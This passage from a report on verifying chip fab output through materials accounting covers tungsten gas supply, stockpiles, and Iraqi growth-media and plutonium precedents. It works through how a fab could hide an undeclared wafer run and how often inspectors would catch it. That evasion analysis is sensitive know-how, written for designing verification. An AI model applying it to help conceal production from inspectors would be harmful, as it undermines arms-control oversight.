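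If the industry held two months of WF₆ and lost all Japanese supply, a quarter of the total, the stock would last eight months. According to TrendForce, a fab would need 18 to 24 months to qualify a new supplier, so stock alone could not cover the change. But many fabs would not have to start qualification from scratch. TrendForce's *Peric Special Gases Drives China's Tungsten Gas Push Amid Memory Boom* (2026) describes TSMC and Micron as existing customers of the Chinese producer PERIC and lists its capacity as 2,200 tonnes a year. Shi Yanhong expects another 1,000 tonnes in 2027, which would replace about half of the Japanese output.

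Replacing tungsten with molybdenum would help much less. Shi Yanhong estimates that 3D NAND makers will use about 30 tonnes of molybdenum in place of tungsten in 2027, which he puts at less than 0.4 per cent of annual WF₆ demand of 8,000 to 11,000 tonnes. That comparison understates the effect because molybdenum is less dense than tungsten and WF₆ is only 62 per cent tungsten by weight. Thirty tonnes of molybdenum fills the same volume as 56 tonnes of tungsten, which would take at least 91 tonnes of WF₆. That is about 1 per cent of worldwide demand, but the share could be much larger at the fabs that switch.

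The deposits China has required on Japanese dichlorosilane since 8 September could become a better test, because they apply directly to a gas that fabs buy. ABC News' *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against exports* (2026) reports that the measure covers companies including Shin-Etsu Chemical and Denal Silane, and is provisional until a final ruling. Japan leads the world in the ultrapure grade that chipmakers need. ABC News gives no figures for imports or chip output.

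An analyst could decide in advance what to check if China's imports of dichlorosilane from Japan fall sharply while its fabs keep processing as many wafers. The checks should cover higher imports from other countries, more domestic production, and recipes that use a different silicon gas. They should also cover a rise in imports before September, since the investigation gave buyers a warning and a chance to stockpile.

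### Four responses that look alike in the accounts

In all these cases, a fab can keep making wafers while its usual purchases fall. It can do this in four main ways, each of which causes a different error in the output estimate.

| Response | What happens to purchases | What happens to use per wafer | Records that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing down stock | Fall, then rise when the fab restocks | No change | Stock counts |
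| Changing supplier | Fall at one company and rise at another | Usually little change | Ledgers from all suppliers |
| Changing material | Fall permanently | Drops to zero for the affected steps | Recipes, purchases of the new material |
| Reducing or recycling | Fall, perhaps permanently | Falls, or purchases per wafer fall | Dispense logs, gas flows, recovery meters |

A mass balance corrects for stock drawdowns if the inspector can see all the stock. A change of supplier causes an error only if the inspector's list of suppliers is incomplete. For example, an inspector who tracked only Korea's imports of hydrogen fluoride would have missed domestic suppliers. Switching materials, using less per wafer and recycling all make the calibration between purchases and wafer output inaccurate, as planned process changes do.

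Recycling can greatly reduce how much material a fab buys per wafer. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* reports that TSMC recovers 80 to 90 per cent of the helium it uses, and that a 2026 disruption in Qatar, which supplies about a third of the world's helium, had little impact. A fab that raises its recovery rate from 80 to 90 per cent halves its helium purchases while running the same number of wafers. Fabs can't recover most spent resist, but the earlier examples of slurry recycling and shorter chamber cleans show that shortages could cause lasting cuts in purchases of other materials.

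A fab could also use these savings to cheat. Suppose the imaginary fab, which declares 600,000 wafers a year, cuts its resist use per wafer by 11 per cent during a shortage and does not report the change. Its normal purchases would then also cover the hidden run of 71,000 wafers. An inspector relying on a ratio measured before the shortage would see nothing unusual. After any serious disruption, the inspector should measure use per wafer again, even if purchases have returned to their old level.

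### How long the materials keep

Shelf life limits how much of a material a fab can stockpile. Photoresist usually keeps for only six to twelve months in cool storage, because its ingredients slowly react and form particles. Slurry lasts about as long, because its abrasive particles settle or clump together, and freezing can ruin it. These ranges are rules of thumb, and the supplier's certificate gives the exact limit for each product.

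Gases keep much longer. Neon is inert and does not degrade. Nitrogen trifluoride (NF₃), WF₆ and dichlorosilane can remain usable for years in a dry, sound cylinder. However, suppliers often guarantee their purity for only one to three years, and the cylinders need periodic inspection.

Safety rules limit how much a fab can store in one place, because resist contains flammable solvent, dichlorosilane is a flammable gas, and WF₆ forms hydrogen fluoride on contact with moist air. Chinese environmental impact reports normally assess accident risks using the largest amount of each hazardous substance that a plant will hold, which would give an inspector a declared maximum. That maximum covers only the plant's site, so a fab could store more in a rented warehouse elsewhere.

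There is little evidence on normal stock levels. The three months of stock that ChannelNews reports was a high figure, reached after two years of shortages. TrendForce's *Potential Supply Disruptions of Tungsten Hexafluoride from Japan* (2026) reported on 8 April that existing stocks of WF₆ would last until the middle of the year, or about 12 weeks. The worked example assumed about 8 weeks of resist. Comparable figures for slurry are hard to find, but its bulk and short shelf life give fabs good reason to hold less of it.

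Kim's model does not show how much perishability limits stockpiling. It assumes that stocks of all three chemicals lose 1.3 per cent of their value every two weeks, or about 29 per cent a year, a rate Kim took from general studies of inventories. Real resist works almost normally until it fails a test, rather than losing value steadily.

### How far a hidden stockpile would go

The hidden run of 71,000 wafers is 12 per cent of the imaginary fab's yearly output, so it needs about six weeks' normal supply of every material. A three-month reserve is enough for 150,000 wafers, about twice the hidden run. A fab with that reserve could supply the run from it, if it is willing to use the reserve and can hide the fall in stock.

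The next table shows what the run would need if the fab had to build a separate stockpile.

| Material | Assumed use per finished wafer | Stockpile for 71,000 wafers | Approximate storage | Keeps for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photoresist | 67 millilitres | 4,700 litres | 1,250 one-gallon bottles, kept cool | 6–12 months |
| Slurry concentrate | 1 litre | 71,000 litres | 71 tanks of one cubic metre | 6–12 months |
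| NF₃ | 220 grams | 16 tonnes | 800 cylinders of 20 kg | Years |
| WF₆ | 60 grams | 4.3 tonnes | 85 cylinders of 50 kg | Years |

The slurry figure assumes 20 polishes, each using 50 millilitres of concentrate. The NF₃ figure is ten times what Runxi planned to use per wafer. The WF₆ figure comes from Shi Yanhong's estimate that TSMC will need 900 to 1,000 tonnes in 2026, divided by an assumed 16 million wafers. The container sizes are also assumptions.

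None of these stockpiles would fill a large warehouse. A stockpile of 4.3 tonnes of WF₆ would be less than half a per cent of what TSMC buys in a year. Slurry would be the easiest to notice, because the fab would have to move dozens of heavy tanks and keep them from freezing.

How the extra purchases would look in earlier years depends on how many years the fab can spread them over. Suppose the inspector uses the calibrated account from the earlier example, with a random error of 18,000 wafers a year and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. If the fab bought all the extra material in one year and hid it elsewhere, the account would show 71,000 unexplained wafers. That is almost four standard errors, so the inspector would detect it 99 per cent of the time.

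If the fab spread the same purchases evenly over five years, each year's total would be only 2.4 per cent too high, which is less than one standard error and would rarely trigger an alarm by itself. Adding up the five years makes the stockpile easier to detect, because the excess grows to 71,000 wafers while the random error grows only to 40,000. The inspector would still detect it only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent if the purchases were spread over three years.

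### Whether expiry dates and longer balances solve the problem

Perishable materials make this kind of cheating harder. A hidden run needs all the materials, so years of stored gas are useless without fresh resist and slurry. A fab can spread its gas purchases over five years, but it must buy most of the resist within a year of using it, when the excess is easiest to detect. An inspector who can track only a few materials should therefore include at least one that spoils quickly.

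The shelf life of resist is a greater obstacle to slow hidden production than to fast. If a fab made 71,000 hidden wafers a year at an even pace, a single purchase of resist that keeps for six months would cover only about 35,500 of them before expiring. The fab would then have to buy more, giving the inspector another chance to notice. But if it made the hidden wafers in a burst of a few weeks, it could use the entire stock before it expired.

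Resist may also still be usable after its expiry date, which the supplier sets to guarantee performance. A fab could test old resist and keep using it on less demanding layers, or accept a lower yield. A state with its own resist industry could store the ingredients, some of which should keep longer than the finished liquid, and mix them when needed. A dishonest fab could also use 4,700 litres of resist on hidden wafers and record it as expired and discarded. The inspector would need the waste contractor's records to check, especially after a supply scare like the one in 2019, when many honest fabs may have overbought.

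Balances over several years smooth out ordinary stockpiling. In the Korean resist figures, this took only six months. Imports from Japan nearly doubled in July, but the average had fallen to 0.99 of the normal level by December. Over the full 18 months, however, imports averaged 10 per cent above normal. Import data alone can't show whether Korean fabs were using more resist or had decided to keep a larger reserve.

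A fab that permanently increases its reserves can appear to be making wafers it hasn't declared. If the imaginary fab raises its stock of every material from 8 weeks' supply to 13, it buys five extra weeks' supply once. Without a stock count, an inspector would mistake this purchase for 58,000 undeclared wafers in the first year. Using several materials would not help, because all of them would show the same excess. Many fabs might restock at the same time after a shortage, so an inspector could face many false alarms at once.

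Some of the extra stock may belong to the government rather than the fab. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security recommended that the US government explore legislation to let the national stockpile hold reserves beyond critical levels, to protect against shortages and price spikes. If these reserves included chipmaking gases, an inspector would have to count them as well as the fab's own stock.

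A longer balance also can't detect material that the fab bought before the balance began and left out of the opening stock. A state that expected an agreement could fill a warehouse beforehand. Resist bought just before signing could still be usable after the 120 days that the draft treaty allows for registering chips, and gas could last for years.

The inspector would therefore have to extend the account back before the agreement, using suppliers' delivery records. One or two years of records would cover nearly all the resist and slurry that could still be usable. The records for WF₆ and NF₃ would have to go back much further, and at a Chinese fab, Chinese suppliers would hold many of them.

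## Earlier attempts to infer hidden production from inputs

In the 1990s, UN inspectors used delivery records to compare Iraq's imports of one material with its declared use. They concluded that Iraq had probably made biological weapons, before Iraq admitted it. Scientists have used similar reasoning to estimate past plutonium production and emissions of the gases that fabs use.

### Iraq's growth medium

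Bacteria are grown in a medium, a mixture of nutrients. Hospitals use small amounts of it to identify infections, but a weapons plant needs drums of it. According to the Middle East Policy Council, inspectors discovered in late 1994 that an Iraqi state import division had bought large quantities of medium, supposedly for the Ministry of Health. The United Nations (2003) lists information from Iraq's former suppliers among the evidence inspectors had collected by 1995.

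In April 1995, UNSCOM, the UN Special Commission that ran the weapons inspections in Iraq, reported that an Iraqi import division had brought in nearly 39 tonnes of bacterial growth media in 1988 alone. Iraq said its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year. At that rate the shipment would have lasted almost two centuries, but the manufacturer guaranteed it for only four or five years.

UN inspectors could account for only 22 of the 39 tonnes of bacterial growth media that Iraq had imported. Iraq said it had sent the other 17 tonnes to provincial hospitals, and that rioters had destroyed them there after the 1991 Gulf War. It produced delivery documents, then admitted that it had "recreated" them.

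The inference did not require a precise figure for hospital use. If hospitals had used ten times as much as Iraq said, or 2 tonnes a year, they would have used 10 tonnes in five years, leaving 29 tonnes unexplained. By contrast, the hidden run of 71,000 wafers in the earlier example would raise a fab's purchases by only 12 per cent.

Other details supported the inference. The medium came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms, although it spoils quickly after opening and hospitals normally buy packs of a kilogram or less. Iraq had bought types suited to growing anthrax and botulinum bacteria, but not the types that hospitals use most. The health ministry had also kept placing its usual small orders.

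UNSCOM concluded that there was a high risk that Iraq had used some of its purchases to make biological weapons. Iraq admitted on 1 July 1995 that it had produced biological agents, and in August that it had put them into bombs and missile warheads. The second admission followed the defection of Hussein Kamal, the general who had run the weapons programmes.

### From kilograms of medium to litres of anthrax

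Estimating how much Iraq had made was much harder. Iraq declared 8,445 litres of anthrax. *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), by UNSCOM's successor UNMOVIC, describes two attempts by UNSCOM to check this figure. UNSCOM estimated that Iraq could have made 15,000 to 25,000 litres, based on the missing growth medium, or 22,000 to 39,000 litres, based on the capacity of its fermenters, the tanks in which bacteria grow. UNMOVIC later estimated that Iraq had made about 7,000 litres more than it declared, or about 15,400 in total, which is near the bottom of the first range and below the second.

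The two inputs were more useful together, because production can't exceed what the scarcer one allows. UNMOVIC calculated that idle fermenters could have produced another 7,000 litres of botulinum toxin, but found that too little medium was missing to make that likely. For a fab, the equivalent rule is

W ≤ the smallest of M₁/u₁, M₂/u₂, …

where each u is the least of that material with which a fab could make a wafer. If a fab consumed enough resist for 650,000 wafers but only enough slurry for 600,000, it can't have made more than 600,000. The rule gives only an upper limit, and it fails if the fab had slurry that the inspector did not know about.

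UNMOVIC's accounts of Iraq's growth medium could nearly balance and still miss a large amount of anthrax. Iraq had imported about 43 tonnes of medium, and by 2003 UNMOVIC could match purchases to known uses within a few per cent. But 7,000 litres of anthrax would need only 140 kilograms of one ingredient, yeast extract, which is 0.3 per cent of the total and less than the 167 kilograms that Iraq reported lost or stolen. UNMOVIC saw no point in investigating the yeast extract further, because more work was unlikely to make the figure more precise. EUV resist presents the same difficulty in a fab's accounts.

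Inspectors also had to decide which product the missing medium had gone into. UNSCOM calculated that Iraq could have made 15 times the declared amount of another agent, the bacterium that causes gas gangrene, from the unexplained medium suited to it. Much of the concern was about an ingredient called peptone. But a former member of the programme told the Iraq Survey Group, which searched for weapons after the 2003 invasion, that Iraq had used about 550 kilograms of "lost" peptone to make undeclared anthrax. Inspectors can therefore calculate the amount of missing material correctly and still attribute it to the wrong product, as could happen at a fab that makes both phone and AI chips.

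Estimates for the nerve agent VX varied even more. In April 1995 UNSCOM reported that Iraq could not properly account for ingredients for at least 200 to 250 tonnes of VX. According to UNSCOM's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), published that October, over 200 tonnes each of two of those ingredients could have produced more than 400 tonnes. Iraq eventually declared that it had made 3.9 tonnes. The larger figures show only how much Iraq could have made if it had used all the ingredients successfully.

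### When the declaring state knows the answer the inspector wants

Once Iraq knew how much medium the inspectors were looking for, it could write its next declaration to match. UNSCOM strongly suspected that Iraq did this in July 1995, by adjusting its figures for medium used and agent produced until they seemed to explain the missing medium. A fab could do the same with its figures for test wafers or scrapped resist. An inspector should therefore obtain the fab's declaration before revealing the suppliers' delivery totals.

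UNSCOM never managed to draw up a reliable balance for the biological programme. The commission explained in its *Letter dated 27 January 1999* (1999) that it had no firm basis for either side of the balance. Iraq had destroyed much of the material in secret, and its declarations kept changing.

The same inspectors did far better with imported missiles. Iraq had bought 819 long-range missiles, and by November 1997 UNSCOM was satisfied that it had accounted for 817. The supplier gave inspectors the delivery figures and the serial numbers of the engines. Iraq said it had destroyed 85 of the missiles itself, and inspectors dug up the remains of 83 engines. However, they could not verify what had happened to seven missiles built in Iraq.

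### What the unexplained remainder meant

By 2003 UNMOVIC had a "strong presumption" that about 10,000 litres of anthrax had survived and might still exist. Besides growth medium, its reasons included evidence that Iraq had moved the agent during the war and doubts about the declared place and date of destruction. The Washington Times (2005) describes how the missing anthrax became part of the case for war. Hans Blix, the chief inspector, put it high on a list of unresolved issues, and Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, dwelt on it in a speech to the Security Council in February 2003.

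The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that Iraq had probably failed to declare thousands of litres of anthrax, but was very unlikely to have kept any until 2003. Rihab Taha, who had run the main production plant, told interrogators that staff had moved anthrax to a bungalow near a presidential palace in April 1991. Later that year they deactivated and dumped it near the barracks of an elite guard unit. According to the survey group, they hid this mainly because they were afraid to tell officials where they had dumped it.

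The inspectors had therefore been right that Iraq made more than it declared, but the presumption that a large stock might remain was probably wrong. Even the first conclusion relies heavily on testimony. The survey group found no physical evidence to confirm the account of the peptone and could not prove that Iraq had destroyed all the anthrax.

For chips, the equivalent mistake would be to assume that every undeclared wafer became working AI chips that are now hidden. Suppose an inspector correctly finds 20,000 undeclared wafers. The fab may have scrapped them, sold the chips abroad or sent them to a secret data centre. The inspector cannot tell which from the materials account, and needs scrap records, sales records or the chips themselves. A state that wants to be able to prove its innocence later should keep evidence of what it destroys.

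### Plutonium and the record in graphite

Some reactors contain a physical record of their past operation, which gives nuclear archaeology an advantage that neither the inspectors in Iraq nor a fab inspector has. Many reactors built to make plutonium surround their uranium fuel with graphite. Neutrons from the fuel turn some of the uranium into plutonium and also change trace impurities in the graphite. The graphite normally stays in place for the life of the reactor, even if the operator removes the plutonium.

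Boron is one such impurity. Natural boron contains about one atom of boron-10 for every four of boron-11. Boron-10 readily absorbs neutrons and turns into other elements, while boron-11 hardly changes. If the natural ratio of boron-10 to boron-11 is R₀ and the ratio in a graphite sample is R, the sample's total exposure to neutrons is

Φ = ln(R₀ / R) / σ

where σ measures how readily boron-10 absorbs neutrons. The amount of boron in the graphite cancels out, so an analyst does not need to know how pure the graphite was originally. In a reactor that has run for years, most of the boron-10 may be gone, and analysts can use elements that change more slowly, such as titanium. A computer model then converts the exposure at several points into the plutonium made in the whole core.

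*Antineutrino reactor safeguards* (2013) puts the error in estimates of plutonium production from reactor graphite at 1 to 5 per cent, and describes this figure as experimentally determined. It cites a 1997 estimate by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory for Trawsfynydd, a civil nuclear power station in Wales. A civil reactor with known operating records is a useful test because analysts can check the plutonium inferred from the graphite against the records.

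Uranium supply gives a much looser estimate, because the plutonium made per tonne depends on how long the operator leaves the fuel in the reactor. If a tonne of natural uranium yields 0.5 kilograms of plutonium after a short stay and 0.9 kilograms after a longer one, a reactor that has used 1,000 tonnes could have produced from 500 to 900 kilograms. Operating records can narrow this range, as process recipes would narrow an estimate of a fab's wafer output.

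Full records can be about as accurate as graphite measurements. In 1996 the US Department of Energy published an account of all the plutonium the country had made or acquired, a total of 111.4 tonnes. The gap between the records and the physical inventory was 2.8 tonnes, or 2.5 per cent. However, the US government was examining its own records, with access that a foreign inspector might never get.

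Outside estimates for whole countries are less certain. *Measuring Very Low Radiation Doses in PTFE for Nuclear Forensic Enrichment Reconstruction* (2021) cites an uncertainty of plus or minus 120 tonnes in estimates of past production of enriched uranium for weapons. That is enough for about 5,000 warheads. The paper tests another physical trace, the damage that radiation from uranium does to a plastic found in enrichment equipment. The experiments detected the dose expected from making enough material for one weapon, and could distinguish weapons-grade from reactor-grade production. *Towards inferring reactor operations from high-level waste* (2024) looks for evidence in the waste left after plutonium is extracted from spent fuel.

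These methods need access to the equipment or waste. *Antineutrino reactor safeguards* cites North Korea as a case where conventional methods could reveal nothing about a period when inspectors could not use them. In 1994 North Korea unloaded a reactor core before the IAEA could take the measurements it wanted, destroying much of the evidence of how the reactor had run.

### Why a fab has no graphite

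A fab does not leave a comparable record, because little of its resist, gas and slurry stays on the wafers or in the machines. Chemical reactions also do not turn one isotope into another as neutrons do. Fluorine, which is in most of the etching and cleaning gases, has only one stable isotope, so fluorine waste has no isotope ratio to measure.

The waste is the closest substitute. Many fabs treat fluoride wastewater with calcium, which produces calcium fluoride sludge. If a fab had put all its sludge in one landfill, an inspector could estimate the total fluorine there and compare it with purchases. But the sludge also contains fluorine from the hydrofluoric acid used to clean wafers, and some companies send their sludge to cement works or recyclers. The comparison might expose a very large omission from the purchase records, but it could not give a precise wafer count.

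Even a physical trace as accurate as graphite measurements might miss the hidden run of 71,000 wafers. If the imaginary fab makes 600,000 wafers a year for five years, the total is 3 million, and an error of 1 to 5 per cent is 30,000 to 150,000 wafers. A physical trace would be most useful where the paper records might be false, because forging purchase orders is much easier than replacing the graphite in a reactor core.

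### Fluorinated gases in the air

Scientists can estimate emissions of some fab gases from atmospheric measurements, without company data. NF₃, for example, stays in the air for roughly 500 years, so nearly all that has ever escaped is still there. Scientists use the yearly rise in its concentration to estimate annual worldwide emissions, and they can analyse old air samples to estimate emissions from earlier years.

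Scientists at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California published the first such measurements in 2008. The concentration was 0.454 parts per trillion and rising by 0.053 a year, which corresponds to emissions of about 620 tonnes a year. That was about 16 per cent of estimated world production, a much higher share than the industry had reported. The measurements showed that the industry had underestimated its losses, but the production figure was itself poorly known.

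By 2011 emissions had risen to about 1,180 ± 210 tonnes, but this was only about 10 per cent of production. An analyst who divided the 2011 emissions by the 2008 share would have estimated production at 7,400 tonnes instead of about 11,800, which is 37 per cent too low. Poor production figures may explain some of the fall in the share, but better equipment and exhaust treatment would also lower it.

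NF₃ emissions continued to grow. The atmospheric concentration reached about 2 parts per trillion in 2019, more than twice the 2011 level, which implies average emissions of about 1,700 tonnes a year over that period. This total cannot be divided by country using official reports. Developed countries began to include NF₃ in their annual inventories under the UN climate convention only in the 2010s, and China, South Korea and Taiwan, where much of the world's chip and display production is located, were not under the same annual requirement. A gap between measured and reported emissions may therefore exist only because some countries did not have to report.

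Regional measurements can show roughly where the gas comes from. When a monitoring station records a sudden increase, scientists use weather models to trace where the air has been. A station on the South Korean island of Jeju, for example, receives air from eastern China, Korea and Japan on different days. This method can separate large regions, but it can't reliably separate a fab from a display factory in the same industrial district.

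Display factories are a serious problem because they also use NF₃ to clean deposition chambers. If they use 30 per cent of a region's NF₃ but an analyst assumes 20 per cent, the analyst will assign 80 per cent to chips instead of 70 and overestimate wafer output by 14 per cent, even if everything else is right. Solar-cell factories and leaks from the plants that make NF₃ also add to the total.

Emissions of carbon tetrafluoride (CF₄) are harder still to interpret, because fabs create it as a by-product. Under the default factors in the IPCC guidelines, a fab that etches with 10 tonnes of trifluoromethane produces 750 kilograms of CF₄, even if it buys none. A process that used a tonne of CF₄ and broke down a quarter of it would leave the same amount unreacted. The by-product rate also depends on equipment. For sulphur hexafluoride, the default is almost four times higher on 200 mm wafers than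 on 300 mm wafers.

Aluminium smelters also emit CF₄, but scientists have had some success in separating their emissions from those of fabs. Smelters and fabs release CF₄ and hexafluoroethane in different proportions, so the ratio in polluted air gives a clue to the source. In 2014 scientists compared such measurements from AGAGE, a worldwide network of monitoring stations, with official inventories. They attributed the emissions missing from the inventories to under-reporting by the world's semiconductor industry between 1990 and 2010 and by China's aluminium industry after 2002. The approach is the same as using two materials to separate two kinds of wafer, and it worked because the proportions differed enough.

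Regional emissions cannot be converted into a wafer count because exhaust treatment changes, which also makes one fab's emissions a poor guide to its purchases. Even without this problem, a single hidden run would emit far too little to detect. If a tenth of the 16 tonnes of NF₃ it needs escaped, world emissions would rise by 1.6 tonnes, less than a hundredth of the uncertainty in the 2011 estimate.

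### When a fab would resemble the successful cases

The growth medium was persuasive evidence because Iraq's declared use was so small. EUV resist would be similarly persuasive if an inspector found it at a company that claims not to make any chips with EUV. The company would struggle to explain the 710 litres needed for the hidden run, except as research supplies. The imaginary fab would need 6,000 litres a year for its 600,000 declared wafers, so an extra 710 litres could go unnoticed among test wafers, waste and changes in dose.

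The missile account worked because inspectors were counting individual objects with serial numbers from a foreign supplier. Resist bottles and gas cylinders can have lot or serial numbers, but the number of wafers each container can process varies. Blank wafers are more like the missiles, because the fab uses exactly one for each wafer it starts. Manufacturers often mark 300 mm blanks with a laser, and an inspector could compare shipment records with the marks on finished and scrapped wafers. The inspector would still have to count test wafers and domestically made blanks, just as inspectors should have counted the missiles Iraq built itself.

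Foreign suppliers were important in both cases. The Iraq Survey Group reports that Iraq later researched how to make its own growth medium to get around sanctions, although there was no direct evidence that it used this medium to produce anthrax after 1991. If Iraq had made its own medium in the 1980s, inspectors would have had no 39-tonne import to find. Similarly, when a Chinese fab buys NF₃ from a Chinese producer, there is no import to find.

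Starting with the supplier also helps inspectors find undeclared sites. Baker notes that an earlier system of nuclear inspections, designed mainly around declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. A perfect gas balance at every declared fab could also miss secret fabs. A supplier's ledger could reveal such a fab by showing deliveries to an unfamiliar address, even if the inspector didn't know how much gas the fab used per wafer.
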